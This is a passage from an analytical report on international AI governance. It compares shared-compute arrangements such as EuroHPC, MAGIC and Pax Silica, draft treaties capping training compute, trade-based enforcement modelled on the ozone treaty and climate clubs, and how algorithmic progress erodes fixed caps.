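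Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI. At the same meeting, President Macron of France said every region should develop its own computing power and language models. This would reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies without requiring either country to share anything, but each region would have to pay for its own machines.

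### Open models as digital public goods

"Digital public good" has an official meaning that is stricter than the economists' "public good". The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which the UN supports, certifies open software, data and other digital products that meet its safeguards and help with development goals. The Alliance is adapting its standard for AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Alliance has not yet recognised any AI system.

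One reason is that open code is not enough to reproduce or check an AI system, which also depends on its training data and weights. A developer may be unable to publish the data if, for example, it contains medical records. In a foreword to the report, the Asian Development Bank warns that requiring full openness could also make misuse easier. The standard is also meant to ensure that a product does no harm, and that requirement can conflict with openness.

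In another foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University says that real access takes chips, data and expertise as well as an open licence. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore recommend a plan for public-interest computing alongside their proposals on openness. They also want continued funding to depend on regular reports of what a system has achieved, not on a certificate alone.

### Can states open something that already has owners?

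Governments agreed on the first rules for the Moon and the deep seabed before anyone could make money from either. The states that accepted these rules gave up claims they might have made later. By contrast, a few companies in a few countries already own the leading AI models and most of the chips. Governments would have to take something away from those companies, or pay them for it, to open these to every state.

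In 2021, Gill wrote that technology companies had presented governments with "facts on the ground" and gained power that limited what regulators could do. He wanted countries to agree on rules for AI before the same thing happened again, but it has now happened with the largest models.

The seabed also shows that an early agreement may not hold once the resource becomes valuable. The United States voted for the common heritage principle in 1970 and is now considering a permit to mine outside it.

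Supporters of wider access reply that it does not require a transfer of ownership. Stauffacher, for example, suggests "negotiated access windows" into existing data centres. Antarctica is a better precedent for this than space, because the Antarctic Treaty let other countries work there without making the seven claimants give up their claims. But the claimants earned almost nothing from those claims, and most other states never recognised them, whereas AI companies earn money from models and chips that courts will protect as their property.

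A country with access but no ownership would also have no say over the rules or over who else gets in. Schlager and Ostrom call such a participant an authorised user. A stronger version would follow the International Telecommunication Union's allotments by reserving a fixed share of a public data centre's time for each country, so that poor countries wouldn't have to ask again every year.

The security objection is that wider access also gives dangerous abilities to more people. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who favour sharing the benefits, warn that advanced AI could help terrorists, criminals and hostile governments to develop biological or cyber weapons. How serious this risk is depends on what states share:

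| What a country receives | What it still needs | Can the provider withdraw it? | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a powerful model | Chips, power and engineers | No | High, because nobody can monitor or recall every copy |
| An account on someone else's model | An internet connection and money | Yes | Lower, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests |
| Time on shared chips | Data and engineers | Yes | Depends on whether the operator checks what users are training |
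| Medicines, money or other benefits | Institutions that can use them | Only future deliveries | Low |

The objection is therefore strongest against publishing the most powerful models and weak against sharing vaccines, profits or safety tests. It is also weaker against sharing older open models, because anyone who wants to misuse one can already download it. A development bank that helps a health ministry adapt such a model adds very little danger.

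Accounts and shared chips fall in between, and they are safer only because someone can cut off a user. The same power makes them unreliable for governments. A provider that can shut out a terrorist group can also shut out a country during a trade dispute, and the country would lose any hospital or tax systems it had built on the service. A treaty could limit the reasons for withdrawing access and let an independent body hear appeals, but the state hosting the machines could still switch them off.

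## What has been proposed for groups of states to share AI among themselves?

European governments already share supercomputers by owning them jointly, which makes a country harder to shut out than if it only had an account. Several proposals would extend this approach to the most advanced AI. These arrangements follow the pattern of an international commons, in which members share something and keep others out. Some exclude outsiders to prevent a catastrophe, some to gain bargaining power against the United States and China, and some to reward the countries that paid.

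### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers with money from the EU and the countries that host them. Albania became the 36th participating state in June 2025 (Western Balkans Info Hub, *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*), so at least nine of them are outside the EU. The European Commission and the participating states each appoint one representative to the board that sets policy and decides on funding (EuroHPC JU, *Governing Board*).

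Those who pay for a machine get time on it in proportion. The main rules are in a 2021 regulation on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added rules for "AI gigafactories", which are data centres big enough to develop and run very large models:

| Type of machine | Most the EU pays | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% of the cost of buying and running it | The host country or a group of countries |
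| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of the cost of buying and running it | The host country or a group of countries |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the cost of the computing equipment | Participating states, which must at least match the EU, and a consortium that may include private companies |

If the EU pays half the cost of a high-end machine, for example, it controls half the machine's time and the host country gets the other half. If several countries paid the rest of the cost together, they agree among themselves how to split their half of the time.

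The EU opens its share to universities, public bodies and companies in its member states and in other countries that have joined certain EU funding programmes. Public bodies and most researchers pay nothing, but reviewers assess their projects first. Companies pay market prices for commercial work, which may take up at most a fifth of the EU's computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* adds that British users could still apply to use several older machines after Brexit, because the EU's research budget for 2014–2020 had helped pay for them.

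A university in Kenya normally can't apply. The board may make an exception for users in any country, but only in justified cases and with the EU's interests in mind.

This arrangement is common property as Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop defined it. A definite group owns the machines, and outsiders get a share only by reaching an agreement with the owners, as Albania did. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the governments on the board have the rights to manage the machines, exclude others and, after five years, sell a machine. A researcher with an allocation has only the rights of access and withdrawal.

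The allocations look like the quotas on an English grazing common, but they only determine who gets the computing time and don't conserve it, because nobody can save unused hours for later.

EuroHPC's current machines are not powerful enough for the most advanced AI. The Council of the European Union expects them to produce mainly mid-sized models, and estimates that the next frontier models will need facilities called gigafactories, with at least three to four times as many advanced chips. Governments would own a smaller share of these than of the current machines. If the EU paid 17 per cent and the participating states together paid another 17 per cent, they would get 34 per cent of the machine time and the consortium would get the other 66 per cent. A gigafactory would therefore be closer to a private data centre with some hours reserved for public use. Public representatives would still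 have to approve any deal with foreign users that might harm the EU's security or interests.

The EU may also give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. If those projects published their weights, the Kenyan university could download a model that it had no right to help train.

### A partnership of "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It calls these countries "bridge powers" because they have good researchers, useful data and some chips but could not keep up with the leaders on their own. It puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at only about 5 per cent.

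They see two dangers for a country without a frontier model. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy sensitive data, demand worse terms or cut off the service. If it avoids those models, its companies and armed forces may fall behind.

The cost of avoiding both dangers is rising fast. Abecassis and colleagues project these prices for one leading training run and for one leading cluster, the collection of linked chips on which such a run takes place:

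| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Cluster | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections assume that costs keep growing at their past rates, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 a year for clusters. They may be far too low. The memo itself notes that the head of the AI company Anthropic expected a single training run to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, and a leading laboratory may carry out several large projects in a year.

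Pooling money helps because a training run costs the same however many countries later use the model. Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million for the 2028 run in the table, and twenty would each pay $330 million. The partners therefore have a reason to welcome newcomers. The fishing crews in the bay had no such reason, because each new crew took fish from the rest.

It is doubtful that the partners could afford to keep up. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues count on Europe having five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion. That is roughly the projected price of a single leading cluster in 2028, and American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would have to invest much more, but hope to make up some of the difference with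 better methods and by persuading researchers to come home. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This measure is generous, since it would include a Canadian who had spent twenty years in California.

The founding members would set the terms of entry. A country might contribute money, chips, data or people and receive licensing rights in proportion to its contribution. The memo's guide for this arrangement is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models.

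The partnership would not need to exclude anyone else to guarantee its members access. A member with its own copy of a model's weights would be just as hard to cut off if everyone else had one too. Exclusion serves the partnership's other aims, which are to give members' companies an advantage over competitors and their governments bargaining power. The memo leaves open whether the partnership would license its models, run them centrally or publish them, but publishing them would give up much of both advantages.

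Using models that others have already published would be cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences forbid military use, and that governments may stop the release of the most powerful open models. But they put the lag of open models at more than six months in one part of their memo and at three months in another. If three months is right, the partnership would pay billions for a small lead.

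The partnership would still need American chips. The United States could slow it by refusing export licences, unless the members built their own chip industry, which would cost far more than the models.

Taylor and Tan's 2025 plan in *AI Multilateralism* would start smaller. A small coalition of middle powers and public-interest organisations would spend 36 months building computers, data collections, models and testing tools that they would jointly own. Taylor and Tan cite a working cross-border prototype as evidence that this is feasible. The coalition's first projects would deal with trade in green energy, putting a value on nature, and monitoring for biological threats.

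Such a coalition could set different access rules for different resources, for example by reserving its computers for members and opening its outbreak monitoring to everyone. Computing capacity is limited, so members have a reason to restrict who uses it. But outbreak monitoring works better when more countries send data, and a warning is no less useful to members if outsiders receive it too.

### One laboratory for the world

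In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose much stricter exclusion for the sake of safety. A treaty would set up one highly secure laboratory as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The member states would ban all other training runs above a certain amount of computing. Narrow systems, such as those that analyse medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

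The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to redesign them so that it could prove they were safe. It would move slowly to more capable models if it succeeded, and stop and wait for new ideas if it failed. Its staff would work on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

Any state could join by signing the treaty and enforcing the ban at home. Members would first receive scientific results, such as new medical treatments, and later a share of the income if the laboratory built safe general-purpose systems. The laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, and would withhold some. For example, a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller and safer model might also make the largest models more powerful.

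People have to enter a fishery before they can take fish from it, whereas MAGIC's members would have a right to some of what it produces without a right to enter.

The ban is meant to prevent a disaster, so it covers members as well as outsiders, but reserving the benefits for members adds nothing to safety. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the laboratory could give a scientific result to one more country at little or no cost, so withholding it is as wasteful as restricting a storm forecast to subscribers. They want to reserve the benefits to give governments a reason to sign. This might work, but patients in countries that refused would go without treatments that cost little or nothing to share.

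### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an exclusive group led by the United States, deals with supply chains rather than models. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026), and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI.

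Countries join Pax Silica by signing a declaration. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes the declaration as an expression of serious intent rather than a binding treaty. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, has endorsed the declaration without signing it.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second declaration in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to a common view of what they need to protect, including the technologies that go into AI and the ports, power supplies and data networks behind them. They also agreed to form working groups on subjects such as supply-chain security and the use of AI in important industries, with five groups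 proposed so far. The declaration contains no quotas, budget or penalties. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, took part in the launch of Pax Silica but is not among the ten.

Pax Silica's members share very little. Each country keeps its own mines, factories and chips, and none has a right to use another's. The San Francisco declaration mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not specify who must give access to whom. Signing it doesn't guarantee supplies either, since the American chip rules of the same month require a licence for most shipments to Singapore, one of the ten signatories.

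The members share an interest in keeping the technology from certain others. If a smuggler buys chips in one member country and sends them to a rival, the controls in all the other countries have failed too. Each member's protection therefore depends on the least careful member, which gives them a reason to help one another. But each member holds its own technology and they have no shared domain to enter, so this is not an international commons in Buck's sense.

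The US government maintains that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", although IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* reports that many see it as a move against China. The San Francisco declaration names no rival, but it refers to "hostile actors" who might acquire sensitive technology, so excluding some actors is clearly part of the purpose.

### Outsiders' claim to a voice

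Outsiders could complain about an exclusive AI group as Malaysia did about the Antarctic Treaty. The complaint is strongest where the group would take away something that outsiders have now:

| Arrangement | Main purpose of exclusion | What outsiders would lose |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | A return for those who pay | Very little, since the machines would not otherwise exist |
| Bridge-power partnership | Bargaining power and a return on contributions | Very little at first, but their companies might face stronger competitors |
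| MAGIC | Safety | The freedom to develop advanced AI |
| Pax Silica | Security of supply, and keeping technology from rivals | Possibly some chips, minerals and equipment that they can buy today |

The Kenyan university has no more claim to EuroHPC's machines than to any other computer that somebody else bought. MAGIC is different because it would bar Kenya from building advanced AI and would also decide how much risk Kenyans have to live with. So Ostrom's third principle, that most of the people affected by rules should help make them, would apply to every country.

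Supporters of MAGIC reply that any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues want the founders to make that promise early and credibly. They argue that the present situation is worse for small countries, because a few companies make the decisions and developing states cannot restrain them. *Taking control* (2023), a second statement of the plan, makes the stronger claim that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of highly powerful AI.

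The plan doesn't give this claim enough support. A state can join a treaty without getting a vote under it, as Malaysia did when it joined the Antarctic Treaty in 2011. Hausenloy and colleagues describe how the laboratory would choose its scientists, with checks on expertise, conflicts of interest and security, but not how governments would vote. They also acknowledge that including more countries may conflict with security, and suggest that many states could take part in the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. A small state could then give up its freedom to build AI and receive some medicines in return, without gaining a say in decisions. The comparison with today's companies is fair, but it supports public oversight in general, which doesn't require a monopoly.

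Abecassis and colleagues reply, more modestly, that outsiders might get more from their proposed partnership than from either superpower. A single state can easily decide to withhold its technology from everyone else, whereas a group whose members have different interests would find that harder to agree on.

### Rival clubs and monopoly

Countries that are shut out of a group can form their own group. China's World AI Cooperation Organization already has 29 founding members, including Indonesia, which has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. Rival groups are a minor problem for a scheme like EuroHPC, because they duplicate equipment, but they would defeat the purpose of MAGIC, which works only if nobody else is building advanced AI.

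The bridge-power partnership would be a new competitor. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the same resources among more developers makes each of them put a larger share into speed. Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect. Their partnership would not need to make quick profits for shareholders, so it could concentrate on reliability. They think this would attract researchers who dislike secretive companies and force other developers to become more responsible to compete for those researchers.

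A careful public project could have that effect, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest. But the partnership would find it difficult to be careful if it followed the memo, which argues that members will escape dependence only if their models can compete at the frontier, and urges governments to move fast before the gap widens. If the partnership keeps up, it becomes another competitor in the race, but if it takes its time and falls behind, members may still have to buy American or Chinese models for their most demanding work.

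MAGIC would end the race among developers by leaving only one, but that developer could then make a mistake that no competitor was in a position to notice. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would protect the project against a bad research idea but do less about the concentration of power, because the same organisation would govern all the laboratories.

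The host country could also be a problem, because it could surround the laboratory with police even if many states legally owned it. EuroHPC has the same weakness, since each of its machines is in some country, but its contracts with the centres that run the machines let the EU's Court of Justice settle disputes. EU members generally obey that court, but no court has similar authority over the United States and China.

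Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want a neutral host, and in 2023 they suggested Singapore, partly because it had strong relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore has since signed the San Francisco declaration, which may make it look less neutral to China.

### Votes for states that do the work

The Antarctic Treaty lets parties earn a vote by doing substantial research, which gave India and Brazil less reason to attack it. This is one way to answer outsiders' objections without giving every country a vote at once.

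An AI group could copy this rule, but the result would depend on what counted as work. If states earned votes by training advanced models, the United States and China would qualify at once, almost nobody else could, and the rule would reward what MAGIC is meant to stop. Many more states could qualify if the work were testing models, inspecting data centres or investigating accidents, and that work would make everyone safer. The bridge-power memo comes close to this, because it would let a country contribute skilled people or data instead of money.

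The group would also need a fairer way to judge applicants than the Antarctic Treaty system, where any voting member can block a newcomer, even for reasons unrelated to its application. An AI group could publish its admission standard in advance and let an independent panel apply it.

Existing members may resist this more than the Antarctic states did. A new voter in Antarctica cost the others no income, because the treaty's members were not selling anything together. In a partnership that licensed a valuable model, each new voter could demand a share of the proceeds. The partners could reduce that conflict by granting votes on the rules in return for safety work, and shares of the income in return for money and chips.

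## Could states cap AI compute, and what would bind those outside the agreement?

MAGIC's members would ban large training runs everywhere except in one shared laboratory. Under two draft treaties, states would adopt the ban without the laboratory. Another proposal would limit the total compute that developers may use for large training runs and let them trade shares of it. Compute doesn't run down like a stock of fish, so in each case governments would deliberately create a limited pool.

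The drafts measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out. This measures total work, not speed, so a few chips can reach the same figure as many if they run longer. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

### Two treaties against large training runs

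*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the simpler draft. Andrea Miotti also worked on the MAGIC proposal. The treaty would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and protection against theft. Governments would report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips, and would negotiate later over an agency to check these reports.

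*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much more detailed about enforcement. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues wrote it and also published a shorter version as a conference paper. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

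| | Miotti | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on training** | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| **Oversight below the ban** | National rules from 10²¹ | International approval and monitoring from 10²² |
| **Existing models above the limit** | Nobody may own or use them | People may go on using them |
| **Checks** | States report their own chips | Chip registers, resident inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
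| **Penalties** | None specified | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force |
| **Leaving** | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up its large chip clusters |

The main practical difference between the two drafts is how they treat existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Miotti's treaty would make all of them illegal. Scher and colleagues think a ban on use is unworkable because many of these models have open weights. They would limit further training instead, since that takes enough chips for inspectors to notice.

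They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute, which inspectors can measure. They chose 10²⁴ operations because they expect models trained below that level with current algorithms not to be dangerous, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. Leading open models such as DeepSeek-V3 had needed more (about 3 × 10²⁴). They call their figures guesses that negotiators should revise.

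### How inspectors would enforce a ban

MIRI's agreement would first give each member state 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a facility that inspectors know about. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each state would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had confirmed their destruction.

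The 16-chip limit supports the ban on training by making large runs slow. Someone who stayed just below it could reach 10²² operations in a week without telling anyone, but would need two years of continuous computing to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

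Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure a data centre's power consumption, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one, so inspectors could also allow only slow connections between them. The operator could then still serve customers with an existing model but couldn't easily train a new one.

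Anyone who wanted to use more than 10²² operations would have to submit the code and data in advance. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing, at the site.

The United States and China would have similar power over the agreement as a whole. They would be the first members of its executive council, each with a veto. The council could admit more countries, but until it did, every other country in the agreement would be bound by limits it had no vote on. The veto would also weaken inspections. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' spies to make up for this.

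### A ban on large runs or a shared quota

A ban on training runs above a threshold limits the size of each run but not the total amount of training. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousand developers could each train a model with 9 × 10²³, using 900 times the limit in total. The ban doesn't ration compute among them, because one developer's run doesn't reduce what the others are allowed to use.

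A quota fixes the total, so one developer's use does leave less for the rest. In February 2026, Christoph proposed such a scheme in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website that gives his own views, not the Forum's. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes" and cap the compute available for them over a given period. Developers would obtain permits, for instance at auction, and could trade them.

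Joel Christoph's model for capping compute is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. The EU handed out too many permits at first and their price crashed, but it later tightened the cap. Christoph writes that emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47 per cent, although other climate policies have also contributed.

Under his scheme, the number of permits a developer needs would depend on its risk as well as how much compute it uses. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, which would be lower for those with better safeguards. If a permit covers one unit of compute at a multiplier of 1, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 could use two units per permit, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 could use only half a unit.

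This rewards safety, but it also means the quota doesn't fix the amount of compute. If every developer brought its multiplier down to 0.5, the same 100 permits would allow 200 units of training. That would be a good result if the evaluators were right about the safeguards, but if they overrated them, the total risk could rise with no change in the number of permits.

The choice between a ban and a quota depends on what creates the danger. If it comes from very powerful models, a ban on large training runs addresses it directly, whereas a quota might let one rich developer buy every permit and train a single enormous model. If each developer of a large model adds its own risk, as in Agafonow and Pérez's additive tragedy, a quota could help by limiting the total amount of such training. States could also combine the two by banning the largest runs and selling permits for those just below the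 limit.

Christoph would enforce the quota with random audits and rising penalties. He wants compliance to cost less than evasion, which requires large fines if audits are rare. If a developer saves $10 million by training without permits and has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, the fine must exceed $100 million for evasion to lose money on average. With the one-in-sixteen chance that the Colombian villagers faced in the forest experiment, it must exceed $160 million.

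Christoph admits that developers might divide their work into pieces too small to need a permit, and that governments might misuse the monitoring to spy on companies. He would spend part of the auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. But he says little about countries that refuse to take part, and a developer could avoid the permits by training its models in one of them.

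### Why outsiders matter more under a cap

When the crews in the bay held back, newcomers had a reason to start fishing. A compute cap similarly gives outsiders a chance to overtake developers who have agreed to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

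Miotti's treaty would enter into force once two states had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry, and it includes no measures against states that don't join.

A treaty can't oblige a state that hasn't joined it, but its members can put states that stay out at a disadvantage. For example, members of the Atlantic tuna commission stopped buying bluefin from outsiders. A group that can't keep a state away from a shared resource may still be able to deny that state something else it wants.

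### How the ozone treaty bound outsiders

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. No country could stop another from releasing CFCs into the atmosphere. But countries that made CFCs wanted to export them, and other countries needed to import them.

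Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. Members also agreed to stop importing certain products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. A non-member could escape these bans if it proved that it was following the protocol's limits.

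The trade bans became more threatening as more countries joined. Suppose joining would cost a state 10 a year, and its trade in the affected goods is worth 40. If members account for a fifth of that trade, the state would lose 8 by staying out, which is less than the cost of joining. Once they account for more than a quarter, it would lose more than 10 and has a reason to join. If it does, outsiders also lose their trade with it in those goods, which adds to the pressure on the next state.

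By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, partly because of the trade bans. Chemical companies had also found substitutes for CFCs, and richer countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply. Members had an interest in applying the bans because this protected their manufacturers from foreign rivals that still used CFCs.

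The members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. For example, electronics companies used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and it evaporated before they shipped the boards. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban wasn't feasible, because a customs officer had no practical way to tell these goods from others.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus tested the same idea for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). His model divides the world into 15 regions. Those that join the club agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff serves purely as a penalty for staying out. It is the same for all goods, however much carbon was emitted in making them, so customs officers don't need to trace emissions.

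Without a tariff, the only stable groups in the model do almost nothing about emissions, because each region prefers to let the others pay. What a tariff can achieve depends on how much the club asks of its members:

| Carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | About 2% is enough to bring in every region |
| $50 | 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible gains |
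| $100 | Even 10% leaves many regions outside |

These results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate with their own tariffs. Nordhaus wanted governments to change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. A country as large as the United States or China might retaliate anyway.

For AI, the last row of the table matters most. A small penalty can persuade states to accept a minor obligation, such as inspecting their data centres. A ban on training advanced models is a much greater burden, at least for a state that expects those models to make it rich or help it win a war. Such a state may accept large trade losses to stay outside the agreement.

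### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of trade pressure to AI. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries whose AI rules and enforcement meet a common standard. National regulators would deal with individual companies, which makes it less likely that international inspectors will pass a company's secrets to a rival country.

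The model is civil aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground an aircraft. The United States can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country doesn't meet the agency's standards, and China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to New York therefore has a strong reason to supervise them properly.

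For AI, the same pressure would build up in stages, and only part of it relies on control of chips:

| Step | What happens | Does it depend on a few states controlling the chip supply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | States agree on minimum rules for AI | No |
| 2. Certification | The new organisation audits each country's laws and regulators | No, although a register of chips would help |
| 3. Import bans | Certified countries refuse goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones | No, but it needs the largest markets to take part |
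| 4. Export bans | Certified countries refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified ones | Yes, for chips |
| 5. Compulsory enforcement | A country can't be certified unless its own laws include both bans | Only for the ban on chip exports |

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each country would usually like the others to stop trading with the offender while it keeps trading itself. If a country must have the bans in its own laws to be certified, the bans apply automatically, and governments that want an exception have to organise to change the rules.

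Trager and colleagues concede that this could also make the system fragile. If a major market left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it, and some might prefer to leave too. Each departure would weaken the threat of exclusion, which is the reverse of what happened with the ozone treaty.

The organisation could license large training runs instead of capping them. Trager and colleagues suggest that developers should need a licence for runs above about 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the two treaties would ban them. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not serve unlicensed developers. States could use the same system to enforce a ban, but Nordhaus's results suggest that they would need heavier penalties to get as many countries to join.

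Import bans would work best against AI that companies sell directly, such as a chatbot subscription. It would be much harder to tell whether a physical product was developed with AI. A battery looks the same whether or not an engineer used an uncertified model to design it, just as circuit boards looked the same whether or not a factory had cleaned them with CFCs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect governments will have to develop new methods.

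The trade bans would probably be legal. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade to protect life or essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A country might have to show that no milder measure would work, and Trager and colleagues think an agreed international standard would help it show this.

A more serious limit is that the scheme covers only civilian AI. An army that trains models for its own use has no exports to lose, although a ban on chip sales could still affect it.

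### Cutting off the chip supply

Only a few states need to take part in a ban on chip exports, because an outsider can't easily replace TSMC, ASML or Nvidia. Production of the special memory that AI chips use is nearly as concentrated, with two or three companies making most of it.

The same concentration makes the ban much less useful against the supplier countries. If the United States stayed outside an agreement, the members would struggle to cut it off from chips that its own companies design. The ban puts most pressure on countries that are unlikely to train the most dangerous models.

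MIRI's proposed agreement is meant to solve this by starting with the United States and China. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders and would control outsiders' purchases of other advanced chips. Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, though members could end that too. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, which would give other states a practical reason to join.

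The agreement would treat factories more strictly than chips. AI chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, bought the equipment to make its own, and then left could keep replacing them. Every sale of such equipment, even between members, would therefore need the approval of the whole executive council. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them before leaving.

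### Sanctions and force

If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, MIRI's agreement would allow members to go much further than trade bans. They would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

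Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how much earlier a state may act. A training run is a much less obvious threat than an army gathering at a border. A state outside the agreement would also not have promised to accept an attack peacefully. If it had nuclear weapons, enforcing the cap against it could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

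The nuclear record that Scher and colleagues cite is mixed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of sanctions, but Israel and the United States still bombed its facilities in 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure with superintelligence would be too many, so they want an agreement to state the penalties that other treaties leave unstated.

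### How quickly better algorithms weaken a cap

A fixed cap becomes less strict over time because developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that training a model to a given level of ability takes a third as much compute each year as the year before. At that rate, a training run at the cap in three years would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today.

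The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty was large, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year. The differences add up quickly:

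| Estimate | Improvement per year | What a capped run is worth after three years | Time until a run of 10²⁴ matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times as much compute | 7.8 years |
| Scher and colleagues' figure | 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 64 times | 3.3 years |
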